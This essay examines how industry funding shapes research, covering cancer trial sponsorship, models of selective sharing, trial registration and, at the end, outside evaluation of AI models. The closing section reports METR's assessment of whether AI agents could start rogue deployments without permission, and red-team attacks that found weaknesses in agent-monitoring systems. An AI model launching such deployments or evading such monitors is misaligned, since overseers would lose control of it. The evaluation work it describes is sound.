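In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney published a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic instead of pooling it into one estimate. They searched three databases, without restricting the field, and found 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions. In 19 of these, according to the University of Sydney (2018), industry tended to favor questions about products, processes or activities that companies could sell. Seven others used internal company documents, which described strategies for steering whole fields toward topics that supported the industry's legal and policy positions. The remaining ten were surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

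In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri said that medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices, and that food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients instead of whole diets. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a separate study in which Fabbri's group examined food-industry projects. Forty percent of the projects concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, and 10 percent concerned highly processed food. Those percentages are consistent with companies preferring to study causes other than their products, but showing a skew would require the same figures for publicly funded projects.

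Most of this evidence shows that sponsored research covers different topics, but it does not show that sponsors changed what researchers would otherwise have studied. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that researchers disagree about whether commercial ties have skewed academic agendas. It also criticizes both sides for relying on surveys, interviews and case studies, because scientists may not notice outside influences on their choice of topic.

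### Federal and industry cancer trials

Trial registers allow a more direct comparison. *Federal and Industry Sponsorship in US Cancer Clinical Trials* (Unger, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,112 federally sponsored and 9,569 industry-sponsored trials that began between 2008 and 2024.

| Type of trial | Federal | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment with a single drug | 48.6% | 77.4% |
| Prevention | 4.7% | 1.1% |
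| Supportive care | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Drugs combined with radiotherapy (share of treatment trials) | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Drugs combined with surgery (share of treatment trials) | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| De-escalation | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Rare cancers | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| Children | 16.1% | 5.3% |

De-escalation trials test whether patients do as well with a lower dose, fewer doses or a shorter course. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that could reduce sales of its drug, so the gap is unsurprising.

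These percentages describe each sponsor's priorities, not the amount of research on each question. Industry ran far more trials overall, so it had about three times as many as the federal government in rare cancers, about one and a half times as many in children, and about the same number in prevention. Federal sponsors ran more trials than industry on de-escalation and on combining drugs with radiotherapy or surgery, so a cut in federal funding would probably leave the largest gaps in those areas.

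Unger and colleagues classified trials by lead sponsor and included only those led by a federal agency or a company. They therefore left out trials led by universities and hospitals, which may address some of the same neglected questions. Several of the researchers work for SWOG, a network that runs federally funded cancer trials, so they have a stake in the subject.

SWOG Cancer Research Network's *In Cancer Trials, Federal & Industry Sponsors Play Complementary Roles* presents the differences between federally sponsored and industry-sponsored trials as a useful division of labor. Companies lead the late trials that win approval for new drugs, and federal sponsors may then test those drugs in combination with each other or with surgery or radiation. On this view, a company's drug trial adds to what doctors know without displacing other research. Agenda bias would exist only if important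 questions went unanswered overall, and there is no agreed standard for how much research each question deserves.

Fred Hutch's *Clinical cancer research in the U.S. increasingly dominated by pharmaceutical industry sponsors* (2024) reports that industry trials enrolled 4.8 adults for each adult in a federally supported trial from 2008 to 2012, and 9.6 a decade later. For children, the ratio rose from 0.7 to 2.3. The ratios could have risen because companies did more research, even if federal research did not decline. But trials compete for patients and staff, and Unger and colleagues worry that questions with no commercial appeal will go unanswered.

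### How funding can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Companies can also choose among scientists who study the same question in different ways. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. Their main example is the antiarrhythmic heart drugs that doctors prescribed based on a surrogate outcome and that turned out to increase deaths.

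In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard limited treatment to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Morganroth and Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, a test that took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts.

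Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, so the money need not have changed his mind. But it allowed researchers like him to publish a great deal, write textbooks and sit on FDA panels. Their method gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry funding. Once a whole field has adopted the method that suits the sponsor, sponsored and independent studies will tend to agree, so comparing results by funder will show no funding effect.

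Holman and Bruner built a computer model to test whether this could happen among researchers whom money does not influence at all. It works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers want to know whether to give patients a drug or withhold it. Withholding it succeeds 50 percent of the time and giving it succeeds 45 percent of the time, but they don't know this.
2. Each researcher has a method that can make either option look better or worse than it is. With some methods, the drug appears to be the better choice.
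3. In each round, researchers test the option they currently think is better. Before any funding, each runs between 50 and 100 trials. They share the results with colleagues and revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.
4. The company funds researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set amount, such as 3 percentage points. The money pays for more trials but doesn't affect anyone's methods or beliefs.
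5. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to choose that researcher's method.

Suppose 5 of the 19 remaining researchers use methods that make the drug look better than it is, and everyone runs 75 trials per round. A newcomer has a 26 percent chance of adopting one of those methods. If the company pays the five to run 100 extra trials each, the chance rises to 45 percent. The five also produce more of the data that everyone else relies on.

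In the simulations, company funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made the problem worse. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had nothing to choose between.

Public grants can add to the distortion. Suppose an agency funds every researcher who runs at least 75 trials per round. A researcher who would otherwise run 60 qualifies if a company pays for another 20. Holman and Bruner found that rewarding productivity this way made the field less accurate. They also found that grants improved accuracy if the agency ignored company-funded trials when deciding whom to support, but they acknowledge that such a rule might be unpopular.

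The simulated researchers are more naive than real ones, because they accept their colleagues' results at face value and never ask whether a method is biased. Real cardiologists eventually ran a large trial that measured deaths, and many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in it. The model also assumes that no researcher is corrupt. It therefore shows that a field can become biased without corruption, but it doesn't show that company money left the real researchers unaffected.

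### Misleading people with accurate results

A company can also use research it did not pay for. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized studies favorable to smoking. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* notes that dozens of sound studies have found no link between tobacco products and cancer, and hundreds more have found one. Some sound studies will miss a real effect by chance, and a company can publicize those.

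Weatherall and colleagues model what they call selective sharing. In their model, scientists test a new option that is slightly better than the old one. Policymakers learn about it from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results that happen to favor the old option.

A small example calculated with their formulas shows how strong the effect can be. An existing treatment works for 50 percent of patients, and a new one works for 55 percent. A policymaker thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the new treatment works for 55 percent of patients and a 75 percent chance that it works for 45 percent. Twenty scientists each try the new treatment on 10 patients. Each study has a 26 percent chance of recording fewer than five successes, so about five of the 20 will make the new treatment look worse than the old one.

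Suppose three of those five studies record four successes each and the other two record three each. All 20 studies together then have 110 successes in 200 patients, exactly 55 percent.

| What the policymaker hears | Belief that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% |
| All 20 results | 95% |
| Only the five unfavorable results | 2% |
| Ten average results, plus the five from the propagandist | 13% |
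| All 20 results, plus the same five again from the propagandist | 53% |

Nobody in this example has falsified or withheld a study. In the last row, the policymaker has seen all the evidence but counts five of the studies twice. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the model without double counting, the propagandist was less effective, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern was similar.

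The policymaker in the example mistakenly treats the five results as if nobody had selected them. If the policymaker knew that there had been 20 studies and that the propagandist had shared every unfavorable one, the same five results would raise the policymaker's belief that the new treatment is better from 25 to about 89 percent. Ten unfavorable studies would be typical if the new treatment were worse, so finding only five is evidence in its favor. Selective sharing is therefore much less effective when people know how many studies took place.

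Sharing only misleading results also depends on studies being small. A study with 100 patients has about a 13 percent chance of making the new treatment look worse, while one with 1,000 patients has less than a 0.1 percent chance. Weatherall and colleagues found that dividing a fixed number of patients among more scientists helped the propagandist. If policymakers still listened to the same number of scientists, adding more scientists often helped too, because they produced more misleading results to share.

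Journalists can have a milder effect without meaning to. When a simulated journalist reported one result for each side in every round, policymakers still moved toward the truth, but more slowly than when they heard two results chosen at random.

Models like these can show that a process is sufficient to mislead people and what makes it stronger, but not how much it contributed to a real event. Weatherall and colleagues argue that their results, together with the historical record, give strong reason to think that the industry's strategy delayed action on smoking. But cigarette companies also made large political contributions, and smoking was part of everyday life. The model leaves out both, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the delay came from selective sharing.

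### Industry ties in social media research

Scientists who study social media often depend on the platforms for data and for permission to run experiments. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms. They counted funding from the companies, employment by them and collaboration with their employees, within the three to five years that the journal's disclosure rules cover.

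At least one author had such a tie in 49 percent of the papers, but a reader could identify a link to industry in only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. Academic editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of the papers disclosed the editors' ties.

The true figures may be higher. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records included only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But many of the missing years may belong to people with other known ties, so counting those years might not add many papers.

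Bak-Coleman and colleagues then grouped the papers into five topics based on the references they shared. Industry ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, social networks and political behavior. They were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, much of which tests why people share false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, which may be more likely to reveal harms caused by the platforms. In an earlier perspective (2025), Bak-Coleman and coauthors had warned that companies could direct attention toward users' choices and away from platform design.

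The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform dynamics group but half as many citations per paper. This fits the idea that industry support led to more work on misinformation than scientific interest would explain. But companies may have supported scientists who already wanted to study it, and the groups are small, at 31 to 82 papers each.

A tie is also much weaker evidence of influence than funding for the paper itself. An author who had recently worked with a Microsoft employee on something unrelated would count as having a tie, and one such author is enough for the whole paper to count. This is how 21 percent of the authors could account for ties in 49 percent of the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticize industry influence even though they disclose some links of their own, including Microsoft funding for a research center to which two of them belong.

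Access to data could also explain some of the pattern, since the topics with the most industry ties may simply be those that most require a company's data. This explanation does not fit the misinformation group especially well, because researchers can test how people respond to headlines without a platform's help. Even if access does determine what scientists study, a company can still shape the agenda by refusing data on some topics. An AI developer could similarly influence which risks outside evaluators get to test.

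### Citations to AI papers funded by Big Tech

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied direct funding, which avoids counting industry ties unrelated to the paper. They used the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded each one. The share with industry funding rose from less than 2 percent around 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

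| Papers from 2018 to 2022 | Industry-funded | Other funding | No funding listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of cited work | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |
| Share of citations to the ten fields industry cites most | 77% | 75% | 72% |

The gap in citations is large, though part of it may come from papers on widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software, which people cite when they use the tools. The medians are a fairer comparison than another measure Gnewuch and Ruas report, by which 12 percent of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations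 each. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the measure favors small groups.

The other findings are weaker than the paper's full title suggests. The title describes industry-funded work as more insular. On the paper's measure, industry-funded papers cited each other 2 percent more than expected, but the excess was larger among papers with other funding and papers with none. The "recency bias" is that industry-funded papers cite work only about three months newer on average, which could easily reflect a different mix of subfields.

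Acknowledgments also miss some company research. Employees who write a paper as part of their job may not list their employer as a funder, so their work could be counted as unfunded. The data end in 2022, before much of the recent growth in AI, and some major developers publish their results outside conferences.

Citations and broad fields are weak evidence of which questions researchers asked within a field. One paper on language models could measure their accuracy and another could look for ways they harm users, and both would count as the same subject. Neither Gnewuch and Ruas nor Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured whether papers reached conclusions that favored the companies. To find out, researchers would need to compare the conclusions of papers with and without industry funding on the same narrow question, as others have done for drugs.

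## Before-and-after studies of trial registration

Publicizing only favorable results is easier when nobody knows how many studies took place. Trial registration is meant to make that number known. It also lets outsiders see when a registered trial never appears in a journal, or when the paper's primary outcome differs from the registered one.

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 led to the main US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would publish trials that began after July 1, 2005 only if researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. Registrations rose by 73 percent in five months. A 2007 US law then made registration compulsory for many drug and device trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated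 with California universities*, the law requires registration within 21 days after the first patient enrolls and a summary of results within 12 months after the trial's primary completion date.

The law exempts many studies, including the earliest drug trials and studies of behavioral treatments. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law's requirements did not apply to most of them.

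### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The FDA had its own register long before the public one. A company that wants to sell a drug must register every trial it plans to use in its application, state the outcomes and analysis in advance, and later submit the raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews to check what journals had published about 74 company-sponsored trials of 12 antidepressants.

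Trials that the FDA did not judge positive often went unpublished or appeared with spin, so 94 percent of the published trials looked positive, although the FDA judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive. Of the 11 papers with spin, nine omitted the nonsignificant primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a favorable result.

The FDA's data show an average benefit over a placebo of 0.37 standard deviations in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so they were not just small pilot studies. Journal articles overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by 11 to 69 percent, though every drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

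Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same main title, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Other trials published in line with the FDA's judgment | 11% | 47% |
| Average benefit in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
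| Average benefit in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11 percent is 4 of 37 trials. The 2008 paper counted 3 of 36.)

The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. It disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those doses did well in trials, so this analysis leaves out many of the results a company might want to hide.

The paper's list of trials contains more direct evidence about registration. Of the 15 newer trials that the FDA did not judge positive, eight have a number in a public register, and companies published all eight in some form. They published only one of the seven without a number. This fits the idea that registration makes a failed trial harder to hide. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could account for most of the pattern.

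Registration did not guarantee an accurate paper either. Two of the eight registered trials, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint paper that combined their data and handled dropouts differently from the original plan. The combined result was statistically significant, but the separate results were not, and they did not appear until the fifth page of the results section.

Turner and colleagues think policy changes probably played a major role in the improvement, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

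### How often researchers switch outcomes

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that had checked papers against register entries. In the median study, 31 percent of trials had a different primary outcome in the paper than in the register. The rate was 41 percent in studies that used outcomes registered before the trial began. Late registration can lower the rate because someone who registers late can enter the outcome already chosen for the paper.

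Some changes are harmless, such as measuring pain at ten weeks instead of twelve because of a scheduling problem. But in the median study, about half of the changes whose effect reviewers could determine favored a statistically significant result. Reviewers often could not determine the effect because the paper did not report the original outcome.

Of nine studies that compared outcome switching by funder, eight found no significant difference, and one found that industry trials were more consistent. The samples were often small, so the studies could have missed a modest difference. Still, they do not support the idea that outcome switching is mainly a company practice, so it is unlikely to explain much of the funding effect.

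Outsiders can also use a register to challenge a paper soon after it appears. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked new trials in five leading journals and sent the editors letters correcting the misreported ones. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, reports of the 67 trials they checked left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure. These counts include secondary outcomes, which matter less.

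### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known before-and-after study is Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They collected the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. They counted a trial as large if its direct costs were above $500,000 a year. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so unpublished failures could explain little of any change.

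They found 55 trials and recalculated each result using the same statistical standard. The counts in the last row of the table are based on the start years they list, which are the first year each trial was funded.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
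| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Compared with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |
| Funding began before 2000 | 30 | 18 |

The drop from 57 to 8 percent is far too large to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin thought registration was the explanation most strongly associated with it. Of the 25 later trials, 12 had a significant favorable result on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have been able to report a success in about half of these trials.

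But researchers who measure enough outcomes can easily find such a result even when a treatment does nothing. The 12 trials therefore show how much opportunity researchers would have had to switch outcomes, but not that the earlier researchers did so.

The Incidental Economist's *Pre-registration of clinical trials is associated with fewer positive findings*, a blog post about the study, called the difference "stunning" and concluded that registering analysis plans in advance was an essential reform. Kaplan and Irvin were more careful, writing that their design did not allow causal conclusions and that many other things may have changed around 2000.

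### Did registration cause the drop?

All the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed between the two periods. The dates also weaken the case for registration as the explanation. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and two of those were published that year. Researchers must have registered most of the 18 while they were under way or after they had ended. Yet only one of the 18 found a benefit, so the success rate was already low among trials planned before the register existed.

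Registering a trial partway through could still help, because it fixes the primary outcome before anyone analyzes the results. Closer supervision by the NHLBI might also have prevented outcome switching, even without a public register. Researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials themselves, whereas the agency was directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later ones.

The two groups also measured different things, but this does not explain the drop. Judging by the outcomes listed in the paper, about half of the earlier trials used a surrogate or similar measure, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Changing these is usually easier than preventing heart attacks. But among trials whose primary outcome was death or a serious illness, 7 of 14 earlier trials still found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

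Papers that failed to name a primary outcome do not explain the drop in successes either. There were seven, all from before 2000. Even if all seven were among the 17 successes, leaving them out would still give 10 successes in 23 trials, or 43 percent. However, the other 23 papers may have named an outcome that the researchers chose after seeing the data. The study did not compare papers with protocols, which could have revealed this.

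Better medical care is a stronger rival explanation. All but one of the earlier trials began before 1990, and treatment of heart disease has improved greatly since then. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks, and a trial has 2,000 patients in each group. If 10 percent of patients not given the drug would have a heart attack, the trial has about a 60 percent chance of finding a significant benefit. If better care has already cut that risk to 5 percent, the chance falls to about 33 percent, even though the drug still prevents a fifth of heart attacks. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could account for some of the trend.

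They were less persuaded that researchers had run out of good drugs. Approvals of new heart drugs had fallen since about 1998, but nearly all the trials tested treatments that had already been studied and approved by the FDA. Earlier study and FDA approval do not make a treatment likely to work for the use being tested, however. Ten of the 25 later trials tested hormones, vitamins, fish oil, magnesium or an antibiotic against heart disease or blood clots in the heart's arteries.

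The study provides even less evidence about sponsors. The trials were publicly funded, and according to the abstract, industry co-sponsorship was unrelated to the results, but the data can hardly test this. Before 2000, papers did not always disclose company support. After 2000, companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 trials, leaving only two for comparison. If registration did cause the drop, the study would mostly be evidence that publicly funded researchers had been choosing their outcomes too freely.

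### Comparing registered and unregistered trials

Researchers can rule out changes over time by comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) made this comparison using 1,122 randomized trials published in December 2012, in any field of medicine. They counted a trial as positive if a primary outcome significantly favored the new treatment.

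Of the 593 registered trials, 52 percent were positive, compared with 61 percent of the 529 unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and several features of the methods, the risk ratio was 0.87 (interval 0.78 to 0.98). In the heart trials, the later success rate was about a seventh of the earlier one. The 2012 trials suggest that any effect of registration is much smaller than that drop.

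Even the small difference may not come from registration. The ratio was 0.87 for trials registered before they began or within a month afterward, and 0.88 for those registered later. Registration should matter more when researchers commit to an outcome in advance, so the similar ratios suggest that researchers who register differ in other ways from those who don't. They may be more careful or work with journals that check. The intervals are wide enough, though, that early registration could still have a larger effect.

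| Funding | Trials | Registered early | Risk ratio for a positive result, registered vs. unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No industry funding | 513 | 15% | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.89) |
| Some or all industry funding | 302 | 39% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.36) |

(The remaining 307 trials did not make their funding clear.)

Registration showed little sign of an effect in industry-funded trials, where it would have to work to reduce sponsorship bias. This is possibly because companies seeking approval for a drug must already commit to their outcomes with regulators. But only 65 of the industry-funded trials were unregistered, and the interval runs from a 21 percent reduction to a 36 percent increase. The difference in effect between the two kinds of funding was barely significant and did not hold in every analysis. Odutayo and colleagues called this comparison inconclusive.

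The study also covers only published trials. If registration pushes companies to publish their failures, the registered group will contain more failures because reporting has improved. The study cannot detect failures that companies still withhold.

### Looking for manipulation in the register's results

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for signs of bias in 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,977 drug trials whose sponsors had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If researchers were adjusting their analyses to make nearly significant results significant, p-values would cluster just below 0.05.

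Studies of journals have found such clusters, but Adda and colleagues found none in the register after excluding one sponsor, Colgate-Palmolive, which had entered exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. They took this for a data entry mistake. The contrast may be partly because journal editors can choose papers with significant results, whereas a register accepts all results.

The one warning sign came from phase III trials, the large late-stage trials that regulators rely on most. In these trials, small companies had noticeably more results past the threshold for statistical significance than just short of it. The excess continued well past the threshold, which suggests that some companies had withheld nonsignificant results rather than nudged them over it.

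In industry trials, the share of significant results also rose from 46 percent in phase II to 71 percent in the larger phase III trials that follow. For trials without an industry sponsor, it was 35 percent in both phases. The rise could mean that companies hide failures when the stakes are highest, or that they drop weak drugs after phase II, which is the likely-winner explanation.

To separate the two, Adda and colleagues read the phase II protocols one by one and looked for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a good phase II result affected the chance that a company would continue. Then they calculated what the phase III results should look like if companies had simply continued with their more promising drugs.

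| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Explained by dropping weaker drugs | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Unexplained | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

For the largest companies, the unexplained part was small enough to be due to chance. This is some of the best evidence that companies succeed partly by choosing promising drugs to develop further. Smaller companies were less selective and continued with many drugs that had done poorly in phase II, yet their phase III results were very good. They may have less of a reputation to lose by hiding failures, and more to gain because they have few other drugs to develop.

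The calculation assumes that a drug will score about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. Phase III trials are usually larger, which makes a real benefit easier to detect, so some of the unexplained success may be genuine. But drugs that do well in phase II often do so by chance, and their later results should be somewhat worse. The method also depends on what sponsors chose to post, and it can't detect a weak comparator or an unsuitable dose.

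### How well researchers follow the rules

Registration before a trial begins has become more common, but it is far from universal. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, combined 40 studies and estimated that researchers had registered 53 percent of published trials, but only 20 percent in advance. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found higher rates in a more recent sample of 362 trials in digestive and liver medicine, published from 2017 to 2021. Researchers had registered 86 percent of them, and 69 percent in advance.

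Journals often don't enforce their own rule that trials must be registered in advance. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 that had not met this requirement. Researchers had registered most of these trials late, typically by more than six months, and had not registered 23 at all. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176, and 96 of these appeared in journals that claimed to follow the rule. Only 24 of the 155 papers disclosed the problem. Of the 72 authors who had registered late and answered a question about registration when they submitted their work, 60 wrongly said that they had registered in advance, though some may have misunderstood the question.

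Registering a trial late can defeat the purpose of registration. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (2025) examined trials of COVID-19 treatments and found 109 registered in advance, 39 registered late and 12 not registered. Eleven of the late registrations came after the trial had finished. In two trials, someone had changed the start date in the register during the study, which made it look as if the trial had been registered in advance.

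Researchers follow the rules on posting results less often than the rules on registration. Among trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022, they registered as many as 16 to 18 percent late and posted results on time for only about half, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026). The 2007 law provides for fines, but Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

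Companies generally comply better than academics. They register early more often, as the 2012 sample shows. Hughes and colleagues found that, among trials published in three leading journals, companies posted results for nearly twice the share that academics did. Blanco and colleagues found no clear difference in early registration by type of funder, but only 40 of the trials they studied had for-profit funding.

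### The effect on sponsorship bias

Registration can reduce sponsorship bias only where the bias comes from hidden trials or switched outcomes. A company can still compare its drug unfairly, by testing it against a placebo or too low a dose of a competitor's drug, even if it registers the trial on time, follows the plan exactly and reports every result. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, also questioned whether registration alone was enough to prevent biased design.

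Registration can probably do more about hidden trials than about switched outcomes, since companies do not seem to switch outcomes more than others do. The best evidence that registration helps comes from antidepressants, where companies now publish more of their failed trials, and from Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials shrank after 2005. Both findings concern similar drugs and could partly reflect the lawsuits and publicity of the same years. They make a benefit likely but do not show how large it is or whether it extends to other fields.

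A large funding effect remains among registered trials. In the data that Adda and colleagues used, phase III results were significant about twice as often for industry sponsors as for others. Much of that gap may come from better drugs or easier comparisons, which registration was not meant to remove.

Even when registration does not change what companies do, it gives outsiders a list of trials to check against the journals. Bourgeois and colleagues used the register to find that a third of the drug trials in their sample had no publication. A doctor who knows that a company ran ten trials and published six can at least treat the six with caution and ask for the other four. Nobody can make a similar count for AI evaluations, because they have no comparable register.

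## Cases of AI evaluation under developer-granted access

In an outside AI evaluation, people who do not work for a model's developer test the model or review the developer's safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. Companies do this work too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators.

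Before a model's release, its developer decides whether outsiders can access it, which version they get and how long they have. The developer also decides whether they can read the model's written reasoning or the company's internal records, and may have a say in what they publish. After release, outsiders can test most models only through the public product, but anyone can download and run a model with open weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with developers. The other three covered open-weight models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen.

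The evidence on whether such access biases evaluations comes from individual cases. Nobody seems to have compared a set of evaluations that needed a developer's permission with a similar set that did not, so there is no AI equivalent of Cochrane's estimate of 1.27. A case can show that a developer was able to influence what readers learned, and sometimes that it did, but not how often this happens.

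### Which risks outsiders get to test

An AI developer can choose which questions get studied by deciding which risks outsiders may test, as a drug company does by deciding which trials to pay for. In an older comment on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a SecureBio employee wrote that the organization wanted to test models for biological risks before release. The employee supposed that, without a government requirement, it was up to each company to arrange this. Anthropic now works with SecureBio voluntarily.

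In early 2026 METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

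Four companies agreed to let METR examine that question, though a company might well prefer to avoid it. But participants could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left, perhaps because it disliked what METR was finding.

Developers have sometimes invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. An Anthropic employee initiated an exercise in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. METR's *Updates* reports that this exercise and a similar one at OpenAI in October 2026 each revealed several new vulnerabilities. Companies have a practical reason to allow such tests, since they need to fix the flaws themselves.

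### Test time and elicitation

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. In a test for dangerous capabilities, too little elicitation makes a model look safe, much as underdosing a rival drug makes it look weak.

The number of attempts alone can change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of tries. An evaluator with time for one attempt has a 5 percent chance of seeing it succeed. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 23 percent, and with 50 it is 92 percent. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could keep trying for much longer than the evaluator did.

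An AI agent's performance also depends on its harness, the program that connects the model to tools and lets it act. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has said a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests a model with a poor harness, or with none, may underestimate what it can do.

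When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. Having fewer safeguards is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request can look incapable of carrying it out. But this help also makes the evaluator depend on the developer's setup, and an outsider cannot easily check whether the developer's own staff get better results from the model.

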